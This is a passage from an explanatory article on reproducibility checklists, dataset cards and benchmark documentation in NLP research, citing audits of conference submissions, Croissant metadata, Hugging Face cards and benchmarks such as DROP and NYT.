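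Some authors were also honestly confused about how to answer. For data they planned to release after acceptance, some wrote "yes" and others wrote "no". A few wrote "no" for items that didn't apply to their work, so not every error overstates compliance.

Overall, submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. When Magnusson and colleagues grouped submissions by their number of "yes" answers, that number explained about half of the variation in acceptance rates between the groups. It would explain much less of the variation in whether individual submissions were accepted.

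Papers that report more facts may be accepted more often because teams with more time or experience do better research and also fill in more details, so the pattern does not show that reporting more gets a paper accepted. The results for individual items fit this explanation better than a direct effect. Submissions that linked to their code scored 0.30 points higher for reproducibility, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those that did not, yet the two groups had nearly the same acceptance rate.

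Papers that introduced new datasets may even have been at a disadvantage. Their acceptance rate was 5.1 percentage points lower than that of other papers, and it was below average even when they described how the data was collected. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that reviewers value work on models more highly and that datasets may be harder to reproduce. Dataset authors in those years had little sign that careful documentation would improve their chances of acceptance.

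### Did the checklists change anything?

Magnusson and colleagues compared the checklist answers for accepted papers with a manual check of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. Reporting rates were higher in the later papers for eight of ten items. Part of the increase may come from the change in method, because authors reported the later figures themselves, while readers checked the earlier papers. Between 2020 and 2021, when the method stayed the same, the rates barely changed.

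*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, June 2026) avoids this problem by applying one method to papers from before and after a checklist was introduced. It examines how papers describe human annotation, the work of people who label data or judge a model's output. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. On a test set of 72 tasks, the model's answers matched the final human labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other (79.2%).

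Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details that the paper reported. They looked for a jump in scores in 2022, when the ACL conferences introduced their current checklist, and for a change in the trend afterwards. They found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. The average score had been rising since 2018, and it rose more slowly after 2022.

This doesn't show that the checklist failed, because the study has only four years of data on each side of the change and no comparison group of similar conferences without a checklist. Reporting might have stalled completely without the checklist. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also point out that it may have formalised habits that were already spreading, partly because NeurIPS had introduced a similar one in 2021. They could rule out the explanation that scores levelled off because more papers were using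 annotation only to evaluate a model. Such papers report fewer details, but scores also levelled off for papers that create datasets.

Authors seem to report size more readily than quality. Papers gave the number of annotated items for 86.0% of the tasks, but described the annotators' training for only 18.7% and released the guidelines for 34.1%. These rates combine all eight years, so they don't show which details papers reported more often after 2022. The sample also favours papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, so the true rates may be lower.

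Publishing checklist answers could have more effect than collecting them. Magnusson and colleagues recommended publication in 2023 to make authors accountable, and ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) made it a rule for accepted papers from EMNLP 2025 onwards. Readers can now compare each answer with the section it cites. Misleading answers could already lead to rejection without review, but only reviewers and organisers could notice them. The annotation study ends in 2025, too early to measure the effect of publication.

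### What audits find in the documents

Audits of the documents find lower compliance than authors report. Arda and colleagues extracted Croissant metadata from their full set of 602 dataset papers and found that a paper documented an average of 19.2 of the 30 fields. Papers on question-answering benchmarks had the highest average, at 21.0, and papers on robotics datasets had the lowest, at 17.7.

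Most of the papers describe popular datasets, so the average for all datasets may well be lower. The result also depends on the coding rules. The 102 papers that volunteers checked average 21.7 fields, compared with 18.7 for the 500 unchecked papers. Nearly a third of this gap comes from the field for whether a dataset receives regular updates, which has an answer for every checked paper but for only 8% of the unchecked ones.

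None of the 30 fields covers item counts, text lengths, vocabulary or overlap, so a paper could document all 30 and still leave out every figure on the 2021 list.

Only 24% of the checked papers stated a licence, while about 88% of the metadata at NeurIPS in 2025 had licence information. The two groups of datasets differ, and a licence missing from a paper may appear on the dataset's web page. Even so, a required field that software can check seems a more reliable place for such information than a paragraph in a paper.

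Hugging Face does not require dataset cards, and many datasets lack them. Yang and colleagues examined all 24,065 dataset repositories on the site in March 2023 and found that only 30.9% had a card with any text, although these repositories accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Among the cards with text, 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five main sections, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Good cards may attract users, but popular datasets also tend to come from larger teams and get more attention from volunteers, which could also explain the difference.

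The sections that could contain counts are among those filled in more often. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) coded 321 cards by hand and found at least partial content in 67% of the sections on structure, 17% of those on how the dataset was created and 9% of those on considerations for use. But a structure section may list only field names and give no counts. Neither study measured how many cards give the average length, which the template suggests including.

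The documentation of well-known benchmarks has gaps too. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) audited the public documentation of 11 text benchmarks, including MMLU, DROP and BoolQ, and five collections of captioned images. They distinguished information that the documentation only mentions from information in a form that others can inspect, such as a metadata field or a scoring rule.

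| Information | Mentioned (of 16) | Open to inspection (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content came from | 16 | 16 |
| Intended users or setting | 16 | 0 |
| How scoring treats valid alternative answers | 12 | 11 |
| Who the annotators were | 9 | 0 |
| Web addresses, language tags or regions of the sources | 6 | 5 |
| Conventions for spelling, dates and units | 4 | 1 |

*BetterBench* found something similar for statistical reporting. At least two reviewers scored each of 24 benchmarks using its papers, websites and code. Most of the benchmarks did not report the statistical significance of their results or make the results easy to replicate.

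### Box-ticking

Critics of mandatory checklists expect authors to write whatever satisfies the form. The 664 submissions with nothing but "yes" and NeurIPS's warning about placeholder text both support this. Hofmann and colleagues cite even clearer evidence from model cards. Only 14% of the cards mentioned risks, and 96% of those risk sections were identical.

The objection applies most strongly to yes/no questions and open prompts for prose. Authors who haven't measured their dataset would find it harder to supply the median passage length and the name of the tokenizer. They could still invent a number, but anyone with the public files could discover this in minutes. Conferences could therefore replace "Did you report relevant statistics?" with a short form that has a space for each figure on the 2021 list.

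### Completeness and quality

Reviewers may also reward full documentation instead of good data, and scoring systems increase that risk. In *BetterBench*, each criterion earns up to 15 points and an average of 10 or more counts as reasonably good, so a benchmark could reach that level with full marks on two thirds of the criteria and zero on the rest.

DROP, whose official scorer is public, shows that a documented procedure can still be a poor one. Nayeem and Rafiei took answers that the scorer accepted and changed only the spelling or the format of a date or time, without changing the meaning. The exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%. The sample was small, and the 95% interval for the drop runs from 36 to 92 points, but even a 36-point drop would be a serious fault.

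Complete figures help readers find faults in a dataset. Arzt and Hanbury (2024), in *Beyond the Numbers*, counted the labels in the NYT dataset, which tests whether a system can identify relations between people, places and companies in news sentences. Of its 266,249 examples, 64% have the label "None". One of the 24 relation types has only two examples, and another has only one. A table of label frequencies in the original paper would have shown users that the dataset can't measure performance on those two types.

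Conferences can also limit the harm from reporting requirements by treating gaps flexibly. ACL Rolling Review accepts "no" as an answer when authors give a good reason, and NeurIPS asks its reviewers to respond in proportion to what is missing. Some gaps are desirable. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that demands for demographic details should not push authors into collecting sensitive information they don't need.

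### The burden on small teams

Reporting takes time, which a large company can spare more easily than a student can. The NeurIPS survey doesn't break its results down by team size, so it can't show whether small teams had more trouble. The most common problems, such as datasets larger than a terabyte, seem more likely to affect large projects.

Some of the recommended figures also take much longer to produce than others. Once a script exists, counting items, lengths, vocabulary and question words in a text benchmark takes a few minutes on a laptop. Searching for overlap takes much longer, because someone has to choose the comparison datasets and read the possible matches. A conference could reasonably require every paper to report the counts, but let a paper skip the overlap search if it says so.

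Organisers could do part of the work. NeurIPS already runs software on every Croissant file, and where that software can load the data, it could also count the records and measure the text fields in characters. Authors would then only have to check the result and add what the software can't determine, such as which text a system reads. To give authors more time, Magnusson and colleagues suggest making checklists, code and appendices due one week after the paper.

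Hofmann and colleagues propose generating cards automatically to reduce the burden of writing the prose parts of documentation. Their system splits each draft into single statements and scores each from 0 to 1 for how well the sources support it. It flags low-scoring statements for a model or a person to correct.

They acknowledge that this check measures accuracy but not completeness. If the sources describe a benchmark as mainly English and Spanish with some questions about Portuguese, a card that lists only Portuguese would pass, because the sources support that statement. An author therefore still has to read the card for omissions.

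A program can count the sentences in a dataset, but it cannot determine how they were selected if the dataset's creators did not record it. Arzt and Hanbury could not find out how the creators of the NYT dataset selected sentences from the newspaper's archive. They had the same problem with TACRED, another widely used dataset of relations, and access to its source texts is restricted.
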